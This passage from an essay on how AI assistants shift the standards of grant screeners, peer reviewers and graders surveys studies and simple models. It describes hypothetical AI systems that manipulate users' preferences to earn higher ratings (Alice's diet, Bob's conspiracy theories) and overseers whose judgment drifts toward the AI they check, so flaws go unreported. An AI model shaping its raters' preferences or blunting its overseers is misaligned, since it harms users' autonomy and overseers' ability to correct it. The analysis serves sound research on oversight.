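Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by a small OpenAI model, who consulted an AI authority that had seen everyone's views. On each of four topics from an online debating forum, opinions clustered near one extreme. Real people might defer less, since the researchers had told the artificial ones how much to trust the authority.

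For evidence from real people, the researchers analyzed a year of chat logs from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. In both cases, the trend turned downward when a new version of the model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. The users also chatted about many different things, and probably few of them were evaluating anyone's work.

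De Freitas and colleagues describe a lock-in closer to evaluation. Over time, panels that screen ideas develop unwritten criteria for what looks promising, and new members learn them by watching which ideas succeed. An AI trained on the panel's past decisions also learns these criteria and applies them to every submission. A dissenting member or a new hire could once have challenged the criteria, but in the AI's output they look like a principled judgment.

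In this case, the panel and the AI agree from the start, so the two-line model predicts no change in either, but a newcomer still changes. Suppose the panel and its AI give originality a weight of 0.5 and a new member gives it 0.7. If the new member moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward the AI each round, their weight falls to 0.57 after ten rounds, and the panel loses most of its chance to learn from someone who disagreed.

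De Freitas and colleagues suggest training the AI on how ideas later performed, such as their sales, so that it learns from something other than the panel's opinion. But rejected ideas usually have no later performance to learn from. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't report a panel in which this kind of lock-in has happened.

### How the people being judged adapt

Writers and applicants also respond to AI, which changes the work that evaluators see. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), 208 people wrote captions for 20 photographs. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT would grade their captions and others that a person would. Everyone had the same instructions to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and could earn a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30%.

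| | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's average grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Human graders' average grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

ChatGPT gave higher grades to people who weren't writing for it, while the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the human graders' scores and half a point to ChatGPT's. Participants who kept their captions short for a human reader therefore seem to have misjudged what human readers wanted. People adapt to the standard they imagine an AI has, which may differ from the one it applies.

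Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders preferred those written for a human grader. Almog and colleagues conclude that expecting an AI grader lowers quality. The equal-length comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the expected grader also affected length, so captions of equal length may have come from different kinds of writers in the two groups. Employers still have a strong financial reason to use AI graders, since ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, while the human grading cost $6,480.

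Grant applicants have adapted differently, by writing with AI. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed about 5,700 confidential proposals that two American universities had submitted to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), along with more than 130,000 public summaries of funded projects. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each summary an AI had written or revised, then measured how distinctive the project was compared with those the same agency had funded the year before.

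Projects with more signs of AI writing were less distinctive at both agencies. Projects with high AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with low use among NSF awards, and about 4 points lower among NIH awards. The analysis compared researchers with themselves, so conventional researchers using AI more can't explain the difference. When the team had an AI rewrite summaries from 2021, their distinctiveness hardly changed, so AI polishing doesn't automatically make text look conventional by this measure.

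High AI use was also associated with a funding rate about 4 percentage points higher at NIH, but with no significant difference at NSF. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says that, to his knowledge, people review the proposals at both agencies. He speculates that reviewers may reward safe, practical projects and that AI helps applicants fit that template.

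Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations, so the study can't show that AI made the proposals more conventional. Researchers may use AI mainly for their safer projects. But the results suggest how a feedback loop could form even if no reviewer used an assistant. Language models learn from public records of funded projects and help applicants write similar proposals. If reviewers fund these, the next models will learn from records that contain more proposals of this kind. Reviewers would also see fewer unusual proposals, and the experiments with rare blue dots suggest they might then start calling milder departures from the norm unusual.

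### Avoiding an AI-like style

Some writers and readers are instead turning away from words that ChatGPT favours. In early 2024, researchers pointed out that ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that these words became less common in the summaries of new scientific papers almost immediately afterwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracts less suspicion, kept becoming more common. Another team credited the fall to the release of a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for GPT-4o to explain it, and that authors were probably avoiding words with a bad reputation.

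Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall in 14,262 papers from a leading conference on how people use computers, in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* Typical AI words peaked around 2024 and then faded. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021 but were back at their historical level by 2026, and vocabulary grew more varied. These researchers don't seem to be converging on a single AI style so far. That is some evidence against an unstoppable loop, though writers can drop a few suspicious words and still write to the same standard.

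A deeper habit may be harder to remove. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. The phrase was about seven times as common in 2026 as in 2019, and papers written entirely by recent OpenAI models used it even more often. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses without knowing where they came from. Hardly any of the 2019 uses annoyed them, but 11.5% of a sample from 2026 annoyed one and 8.3% annoyed the other.

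Yet the people and AI judges who rate answers for training tend to favour those containing the phrase, and so do several reward models. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that telling readers what one doesn't mean looks careful in a single answer and becomes irritating only over a whole text. If so, an AI trained on ratings of single answers learns a standard that the same people would reject when reading a long document. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the researchers checked an open model at three stages of training and found that it used the phrase no more after learning from preferences than before.

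Exposure can also make people less tolerant of a style. The Ghanaian graders, for example, grew more sceptical of AI-written essays even though nobody had asked them to look for AI writing. The two annotators are a weaker example. In a later session, one found 17.9% of the 2026 uses annoying, up from 11.5%, and reported becoming more sensitive to them. But the other's rate fell to 5.0%, and both had expected from the start to dislike the recent uses.

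In the two-line model, p is negative for evaluators who move away from the AI's standard. If p is −0.05 and q is 0.3, the screener and the AI settle at 0.56. The screener ends up valuing originality more than before, and the AI moves in the same direction.

Colleagues, examiners and results can also pull evaluators back toward their old standard. If evaluators move even 2% of the way back each round, and the AI keeps learning from them, both eventually return to the original 0.5. But with p at 0.1 and q at 0.3, halving the remaining distance in the last part of the return takes about 46 rounds, or more than 11 years if a new assistant arrives every three months.

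### Which parts of the loop researchers have seen

| Part of the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| An assistant changes judgments that people later make alone | Observed in simple tasks over short periods |
| Assisted ratings become training data and test answers | Observed at Skywork |
| The trained AI exaggerates what raters prefer | Observed in reward models |
| Writers adapt to an AI grader | Observed in one experiment |
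| Evaluators use an assistant trained on their own assisted ratings, and their standards move again | Modelled only |
| Human and AI standards settle on a compromise, run away or lock in | Modelled only |

The observations come from different people doing different tasks with different AIs, so joining them into one loop is still guesswork. To observe a complete loop, researchers would need the records that Pedreschi and colleagues call for, which show, for every round, what the system suggested, how people responded and how the developer retrained the system on those responses. To study evaluators, they would also need judgments made without the assistant in each round.

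## Is adopting the assistant's standard learning, and who then sets the standard?

Evaluators who move toward an AI assistant's standard may be learning. If the assistant judges better than they do, keeping the old standard would be stubborn, and carry-over would be a benefit, as it was for people who worked with an accurate algorithm. Learning is fairly easy to recognise when the work has a right answer, but much harder when a standard can be measured only against another standard.

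### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence of learning comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that professionals found strange. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by using KataGo, a program that plays better than any person, to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

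The quality of Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before these programs, the move that first left a familiar sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, such moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

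Memorising the programs' moves could explain at most part of this improvement. The moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that no earlier game in the data contained. The players seem to have changed their view of what makes a move good and applied it to positions that no program had shown them.

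Because KataGo did the scoring, players who had only picked up its mistakes would also have seemed to improve. This is a small worry in Go, because the rules determine who wins and the programs beat the best human players. But players' sense of which moves are beautiful may also have changed, and game results can't show whether it changed for the better.

### Peer reviews that editors preferred

Reviewers of research papers might also have something to learn from AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well for detailed reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI's reviews with the experts' 134 reviews of the same drafts, overall and in areas such as methods, framing and sources. An AI review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it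 regardless of which review was shown first, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

With web search, Claude's reviews won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the experts' reviews won none. AI models can favour text by other AI models, so three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each without knowing where the reviews came from. They chose the AI's review 26 times out of 30. The editors had not read the papers, as EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out. Claude's reviews were also more accurate, even when it had no web search. Checks against the papers found errors in 5% of the assessed claims from those reviews and in 16% of those from the experts' reviews.

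The error rates are a good reason to call it learning when reviewers adopt the AI's standard for checking claims. Anyone can look up whether a paper contains the analysis a reviewer says is missing, so reviewers who began to check their claims as carefully as the AI would have improved. The editors' choices show only that the AI wrote better reviews by the standard the editors already had. They don't show that reviewers should adopt the AI's standard for judging papers, for example by giving more weight to reproducibility and less to clarity, as the AI-written reviews at ICLR did.

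The service also asked reviewers for help with revising and told them not to dwell on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, thinks the result may justify giving AI a larger role in helping authors. But he argues that an accountable person still needs to decide what a field should read.

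### Work with no final score

Suppose someone who screens grant proposals gave originality a weight of 0.5, but gives it 0.35 after a year of working with an AI assistant. Many such changes together would produce the outcome that *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (Nesseler, 2026) predicts. The screener may have learned that original proposals usually fail, or may just be used to the assistant's view. Three things could help tell these apart: whether the screener's decisions turn out better, whether the screener endorses the change on reflection, and whether good reasons produced it.

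Better outcomes would be the most convincing evidence of learning, but someone has to decide which outcomes count. Suppose the funder reviews the projects ten years later. The shift toward completeness will probably look wise if the funder counts how many projects finished on time, but it may look foolish if the funder counts discoveries that opened a new field. To choose between these measures, the funder has to decide how much originality matters, which is the question it started with.

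Outcomes can still test the factual beliefs behind a standard. If the screener gave budgets more weight because the assistant said that detailed budgets predict success, the funder's records might confirm or refute that claim. But outcomes can't show how much one kind of success is worth compared with another. A panel choosing between research on a rare fatal disease and research on a common mild one could know every consequence of both projects and still disagree about which to fund.

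### Endorsement by a standard that has moved

Asking the screener to reflect on the change seems to respect their own judgment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much people support the course events took, judged by their preferences at the end. But by then, the screener's preferences include the new weights.

Suppose the screener can fund only one of the two proposals used earlier. A scores 0.8 points higher than B under the screener's original weights, but 2.2 points lower under the assistant's. A screener who has fully adopted the assistant's weights will look back on choosing B as the right decision, even though the same screener would have considered it wrong a year earlier.

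The same thing happens with any two standards. Let S be the score a standard gives, and let x be the proposal that each standard ranks highest:

S_old(x_old) ≥ S_old(x_new)

S_new(x_new) ≥ S_new(x_old)

Screeners who make their choices using the assistant's standard, and then review them using only that standard, will approve of them whether the assistant taught them well or misled them. Their approval is therefore no evidence that their judgment has improved.

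Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the general problem of which preferences should count when an AI can change them. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up happily eating badly. Alice endorses this outcome by then, though she might have found it horrifying at the start.

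Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences an AI should serve, and find serious faults in all of them. Four of the rules translate readily into ways of judging a change in an evaluator's standard:

| Standard used to judge the change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The evaluator's new standard | It approves whatever change has taken place |
| The evaluator's old standard | It counts every disputed new choice as a mistake, so learning looks like error |
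| The standard the evaluator would have reached without the assistant | It leaves no room for improvement that only the assistant could bring |
| Both the old and the new standard, which must agree | It permits very little change |

Researchers can at least measure the standard evaluators would have reached without the assistant by using an unassisted comparison group. But unassisted evaluators can also drift for poor reasons, so the group provides a baseline and does not show what the standard should be.

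Requiring both standards to agree is the most cautious of the four. Carroll and colleagues call an AI's behaviour unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose the assistant points out a statistical mistake in proposal A, and the screener lowers its rating for rigour from 5 to 4. Rigour has a weight of 0.3 in both standards, so A loses 0.3 points under either, and the original screener would have wanted the correction. A change of weights that reverses the choice between A and B can't pass this test, because it is a loss under one standard and a gain under the other.

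This rule separates correcting mistakes from everything else, but it would also disqualify most education. Carroll and colleagues admit that in some settings it permits only inaction, and they doubt that a formal rule can solve the problem. In another of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he doesn't want beforehand but would be glad of afterwards. The same numbers would also describe a successful introduction to opera.

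The circularity is weaker in practice, because an assistant rarely changes everything an evaluator cares about. The screener may still want to fund research that helps patients, and can ask whether the new weights serve that aim. This check counts for more when the assistant has had little influence on the aim. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the related argument that the more power a system has to shape preferences, the less people's choices and purchases show that it benefits them, and the greater the need for reflective endorsement, independent measures of well-being and ways to reverse the influence.

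### Reasons and exposure

A change in an evaluator's standard seems more like learning when an argument produced it than when the evaluator only saw the assistant's verdicts several hundred times. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, makes roughly the same distinction. It doesn't count a change as distorted value judgment if the AI corrected a factual misunderstanding and the person's values adjusted as a result, or if the AI helped the person articulate values they already held.

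Reading the assistant's reasons isn't enough to count as learning. At MIT Solve, screeners who saw GPT-4's written reasons followed its recommendations more often, but they were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If a bad argument would have convinced an evaluator equally well, the argument's quality played no part in changing their standard. A better sign of learning is that the new standard depends on the reason being true. If a screener starts to favour detailed budgets because they believe these predict success, and the funder's records then show that they don't, the screener should stop giving them extra weight.

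Exposure can also teach people things that nobody can put into an argument. New examiners learn to recognise excellent essays partly by reading many of them, and people come to like unfamiliar music by listening to it. If only explicit reasons could justify a change in standards, most expert taste would be unjustified.

Judging a change therefore requires some knowledge of how it happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches this conclusion about people whose moral choices shift while researchers collect them to train an AI. The answers alone don't show whether someone is still working out what they think, in which case their later answers deserve more weight, or is answering inconsistently, in which case the shift is noise to discount.

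Preserving people's old standards also has drawbacks. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. King and Worthington list well-known faults of human peer review, including bias toward certain authors and methods and resistance to unorthodox findings. A reviewer who dropped such a bias after using an AI would have moved toward the assistant's standard and become a fairer judge.

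### Value capture

*Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), offers a way to criticise a change in standards without first settling which standard is right. Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, and then lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. He describes two friends of a relative who skipped the opera on holiday because it wouldn't add to their Fitbit step counts. They probably never decided that steps mattered more than art.

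The captured person may not notice, because their stated values can stay the same. Nguyen calls this application capture. For example, an academic may still claim to care about truth and understanding but judge each article by its citations. Similarly, a screener may stop assessing originality but still say that it matters most. Both would sincerely endorse their old values if asked to reflect.

Simplified values are not harmful in themselves. Someone who wants to feel healthier can set a step target, check after a few months whether they feel healthier, and change the target if not. A grant officer can use an AI's checklist in the same way. Value capture begins when the officer stops comparing the checklist with the programme's purpose. People new to a job may be especially vulnerable, since simplified values can take over while their own are still developing, as Nguyen said in an interview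 quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

Nguyen's main objection is that ready-made values fit people badly. People do better when they adjust their values to their own experience, but large institutions need measures that stay the same everywhere. This argument applies only partly to evaluators. A marker who tailored the pass mark to their own temperament would be unfair to students, and one purpose of a rubric is to make markers less individual.

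The argument works better for the institution that employs the marker. Nguyen draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that American law schools pursued quite different missions until a magazine began to rank them, after which most reoriented themselves toward the ranking. A foundation that supports local projects could also lose what distinguishes it if its staff adopt a general assistant's standard for a strong proposal. An assistant is easier to adjust than a Fitbit, because staff can tell it about the foundation's purpose. But they have to notice the mismatch first, and the assistant's fluent account of a strong proposal may make that harder.

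### The right to decide and the power to shape criteria

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Institutions that use AI assistants often point out that a person makes the final decision, but that person may have formal authority and little real authority.

In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate recommends one. The boss learns enough to judge the projects with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who knows enough chooses the project they like best. One who doesn't will approve the recommendation, because a guess would probably turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in this share of cases:

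(1 − E) × e

Suppose a screener has time to study only 20% of applications properly (E = 0.2), and the AI always has a recommendation (e = 1). The AI then effectively decides the other 80%. Accepting its advice can still be sensible. If the AI's recommendation gives the screener, on average, 90% of the benefit of the best choice, the screener gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92% of the possible benefit while doing a fifth of the reading. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent deadlines among the conditions that give subordinates real authority, and MIT Solve's screeners worked against a timer.

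The model assumes that the boss's preferences stay fixed. If the screener gradually comes to prefer what the AI prefers, giving them more time to read no longer restores control. A screener who studied every application would have an E of 1, so by this measure the AI would have no real authority, yet the screener would still choose the AI's favourites.

The political theorist Steven Lukes discussed this kind of influence in *Power: A Radical View*. Earlier theories looked for power in people's behaviour, as Social Theory Applied's *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013) explains. Lukes argued that power can also shape people's beliefs and desires, and suggested that its supreme exercise is "to get others to have the desires you want them to have".

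An AI assistant can influence verdicts, criteria or both without changing who has the right to decide. An organisation's rules show only who has that right.

An assistant can affect what people look for even if it gives no advice beforehand. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) considers AI reports that reach a journal after its reviewers have finished. Reviewers who know in advance which issues the report will cover may still change which questions they investigate. A reviewer might reasonably leave the statistics to the AI, and over several years could stop thinking of statistics as part of the job.

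### Four answers

One answer is that evaluators set the standard as long as they can still revise it. This is right for someone like Nguyen's careful Fitbit user, who borrows a standard and keeps checking it. But having the option to revise isn't enough. Evaluators can be said to set their own standard only if they keep considering whether they agree with the one they are given. About half of the teachers who received AI-drafted feedback never edited any of it. Some may have read every draft and agreed, but others may have stopped considering whether they agreed.

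It seems better to say that the assistant supplies the standard than that it sets it. The evaluator's new weights came from the assistant, but setting a standard usually also means choosing it and being able to defend or withdraw it. The wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment also moved people's estimates, and nobody would hold the wheel responsible for them.

The company that trained the assistant has a stronger claim to setting the standard. It selects the training data, instructs the raters, and can change the standard for all of its customers with one update. According to EconoTimes, King and Worthington discuss the concern that wide use of AI reviewers could concentrate influence among a few providers, though they didn't measure it. Yet a company may never have considered how its model weighs originality against completeness. Much of an assistant's standard is a by-product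 of training, like the reward models' tendency to favor jargon, though leaving a by-product in place becomes a choice once the company knows about it.

The company may share control of the standard with its customers. At MIT Solve, for example, GPT-4 applied a standard that was partly the organisation's own. King and Worthington suggest that journals could require authors to submit an AI review made with the journal's official prompt, along with a letter explaining where they disagree with the review. The editors who wrote the prompt would then set much of the standard, and everyone could read the prompt.

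The standard may also emerge as evaluators and assistants adapt to each other, without anyone having wanted it. Something similar happened with the law schools. The magazine chose a formula for its ranking, but it presumably didn't intend to make the schools abandon their missions, and each school had reasons to go along. Lukes's description of power fits such a case badly, because it refers to desires that someone wants others to have.

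This last answer is probably the most accurate for general-purpose assistants at present, but it can excuse the people involved too easily, because a particular company or employer may still be able to change a standard that nobody chose.

### Exchanging the assistant

An organisation could find out how much its evaluators depend on the assistant by replacing it with one that applies a different standard and seeing whether their judgments shift to match.

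Suppose an assistant gives originality a weight of 0.2, and a group of screeners who have used it for six months give it 0.35 when they judge alone. For half of them, the organisation switches to an assistant that gives originality 0.7. Six months later, these screeners give it 0.60, while those who kept the first assistant give it 0.33. The share of the assistants' difference that the screeners followed is

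(0.60 − 0.33) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 54%

The people, the type of work and the employer are the same for both halves, so the difference must come from the assistants. A difference close to zero would mean the assistants have little influence on the screeners' standard, at least over six months.

| After the exchange, the evaluators | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Return to the standard they had before using AI | The first assistant's influence lasted only while they used it, and the new one has none |
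| Follow the new assistant | Whichever assistant is in use supplies the standard |
| Keep the first assistant's standard | They have made it their own, by learning or by habit |
| Follow an assistant only when its reasons are good | They are learning |

To check for the last result, the organisation also needs to vary the quality of the assistant's reasons. It could give one group an assistant that gives sound evidence for its weights, and another group an assistant that gives fluent but mistaken arguments for the same weights. Judges who are learning should follow the first assistant much more than the second. The test works even where nobody knows the right weights, as long as someone can tell a sound argument from a mistaken one.

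What the organisation learns depends on whether it changes the instructions or the model. If it changes only the instructions, evaluators whose judgments shift in response are following whoever wrote the instructions. If it switches only the model, to one from another company, evaluators whose judgments shift are following something that came from the model companies.

Ordinary products may differ enough for the test to work. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) reports that three AI systems reviewed 315 papers for Agents4Science, a 2025 conference hosted by Stanford, and gave average scores of 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2. There were 830 reviews in total, too few for every system to have reviewed every paper, so some of the gap may come from differences between the papers. Systems can also be equally strict and share a blind spot, as GPT-4 and Llama may have done in the vaccine study. Evaluators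 could then depend heavily on AI without the exchange revealing it, unless the organisation deliberately built an assistant with a different standard.

No one seems to have run this test on evaluators' criteria. In the closest experiment, by Glickman and Sharot, people judged moving dots with an accurate algorithm and a biased one in turn, and both influenced them about equally. That looks more like following than learning, although the participants had no feedback from which to work out which algorithm to trust. Gans proposes a simpler experiment, in which journals would randomly choose which reviewers receive an AI's report and compare how much the reviewers disagree. This would reveal some of the AI's influence without anyone having to know how good the papers are.

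An exchange on live decisions would also affect real applicants, since their chances would depend on which assistant their screener happened to have. Running it on past proposals would avoid this.

### Overseers who learned from the system they oversee

The origin of a good standard may not matter much to a teacher, but it matters a great deal to someone whose job is to check an AI. A check is useful only where the AI is wrong, and an overseer who shares the AI's standard will tend to be wrong in the same places.

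Suppose the screener now oversees the AI and reports a problem whenever its score is at least 1 point higher than the screener's own. With the weights used earlier, the screener will report any proposal that is at least 3.3 points more complete than it is original. Proposal B, with a gap of 5 points, is one of them. If the screener moves a fraction m of the way toward the AI's weights, the difference between their scores shrinks to

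(1 − m) × 0.3 × (completeness − originality)

After moving 40% of the way, the screener reports only proposals with a gap of at least 5.6 points, so proposal B passes without a report. The screener is as careful and skilled as before, but fewer reports would reach the developer, who might conclude that the AI had improved.

Learning from a system can improve an overseer's judgment in general while making them worse at judging that system. A Go player who has studied with KataGo can spot most people's bad moves more reliably than before, and probably some bad moves by weaker programs. But the same player would have trouble noticing a mistake in how KataGo evaluates positions.

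Training can make the problem worse if the AI's reward depends on the overseer's ratings. Carroll and colleagues show how with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Bob's rating is −100 the first time the AI exposes him to them, because he dislikes it, and +100 each time after that, because he has changed. Over H rounds, the AI's total is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

which is positive whenever H is greater than 2. Training that rewards the total will favour changing Bob, and nobody has to intend it. They argue that the usual way of training language models on human preferences creates a similar incentive even without a long sequence of rounds. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer that persuades them to rate it highly earns as much as one that deserves it. Collecting fresh ratings doesn't necessarily help, since people whose preferences have changed may simply confirm them.

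### Teachers and professions

This argument may seem to apply too widely, since almost everyone gets their idea of good work from someone else. Teachers shape their pupils' standards and senior doctors shape those of junior doctors, but nobody concludes that they rule over the people they teach.

The objection is right that a standard can be legitimate even if it comes from outside, and Nguyen agrees. He describes a friend who taught him to hear what was good in jazz. He thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly what she valued. He used her guidance to get started and then developed his own taste. An assistant could help a new grant officer in the same way if the officer argued with it, tried other views and eventually disagreed with it about some things.

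But each teacher usually influences only a few people, and teachers differ from one another. Suppose 100 mentors each give originality a weight that is off by about 0.1, in unrelated directions, and every pupil moves halfway toward their own mentor. Each pupil shifts by about 0.05, but their average shifts by only about 0.005, and they continue to disagree with each other. If all the pupils learn from one assistant that is off by 0.1, they all shift by 0.05 in the same direction. Dolan mentions a related worry, that heavy reliance on AI could make scientific thinking more uniform. The contrast is less sharp in real professions, where mentors share fashions and went to the same schools.

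Some professions do control their newcomers, at least for a time. Examining boards decide who may practise, and trainees who reject the accepted standard may never get the chance to change it. People tolerate this partly because the profession has to answer to courts, patients and rival schools of thought, and because its newcomers eventually run it, whereas an assistant's users don't come to run the company that makes it.

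The comparison also leaves out oversight. Pupils don't normally have to certify that their teacher is safe to employ, and when someone would have to judge the person who trained them, institutions tend to look for another judge. A hospital investigating a surgeon's results would not rely only on doctors who had learned from that surgeon what a good result looks like, even if the surgeon had taught them well.

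## Which safeguards keep evaluators' standards independent?

Human evaluators are often the only check on an AI assistant's judgments, so organisations need ways to keep evaluators' standards from drifting toward the assistant's. Researchers have tested several simple safeguards, mostly in single sessions and mostly by counting how often people follow wrong advice. These tests give limited evidence that the safeguards keep standards independent, because a safeguard can improve an evaluator's verdicts during a session without protecting the standards they use a month later.

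### Giving a verdict first

Evaluators who record a verdict before seeing the AI's can't anchor that verdict on it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with 150 people who read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. In one of the three cases, the supposed AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it.

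The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people had a similar result. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's wrong assessment, although *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this research as evidence that people blindly agree with an AI. Most of the others who answered wrongly chose "medium", as if to compromise.

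Time pressure may make evaluators rely more on AI advice. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants gave the AI's advice about as much weight as their own independent assessments, and the advice influenced them more when they were short of time.

Specialists seem to hold on to their first verdicts more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer than the others, but they considered the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, their independence partly meant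 ignoring good advice.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Whether the AI gave its diagnosis before or after people made their own had no significant effect on final accuracy, but it seemed to affect deference. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Xu and colleagues classed these physicians as deferential. However, physicians working alone put the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so some of them would have met that definition without deferring.

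People can also perform worse when they give their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), 70 doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

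Doctors in the trial who went first gave the AI their diagnoses along with the case, and its supposedly independent analysis often repeated them. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. Developers can avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's diagnoses.

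Having evaluators judge before they see the AI's answer can protect each verdict from that answer, but not from what they learned from earlier ones. Glickman and Sharot's participants always judged the faces before seeing the AI's answer, yet their initial judgments still drifted toward its bias. An organisation could withhold the AI's answers until an evaluator has finished a whole batch, which should make the AI's standard harder to learn, though probably not impossible.

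*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* agrees that grading first removes anchoring, but objects that it leaves raters without support on the tasks where they most need it. It is hard to compare a long answer with a complex rubric and sum up the result in one number. Raters interpret the rubric differently, overlook relevant information and lose interest.

Alternatively, experts can decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, and an AI can look for them in many answers. A grant screener, for example, might list "names a partner hospital" and "explains why existing treatments fail". The screener keeps control of the criteria but gives up some control over how to interpret them, because the AI decides which passages count as a match. The method also works better for facts than for qualities such as originality.

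### Writing criteria first

Evaluators can protect their criteria by listing them before they see the AI's. They should read some of the work before writing the list, since people discover many of their criteria while grading. They can then compare the two lists and record a reason for each criterion they add or drop.

There is only indirect evidence that evaluators' standards stay more independent when they write their own before seeing the AI's. In Choi and colleagues' study, the two people who worked without AI identified topics that GPT-4 had missed, and the teachers who found fault with MagicSchool's rubric had already written their own. Neither study compared people who wrote their own version first with people who started from the AI's draft.

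A team also needs more than one or two people without the AI's list. If each of them has a probability p of naming a criterion that the list lacks, the chance that at least one of k people names it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each person independently has a 30% chance of catching the omission, two people would catch it 51% of the time and five would catch it 83% of the time. Each person needs time to write a list, and the team needs more time to combine the lists.

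The safeguard fails if the team drops every criterion that only one person named, since those may be the ones the AI missed. It also fails gradually if the same people use the assistant for other work. A teacher who has graded with an AI's rubric all year may write much the same rubric from memory.

### Keeping some work unassisted

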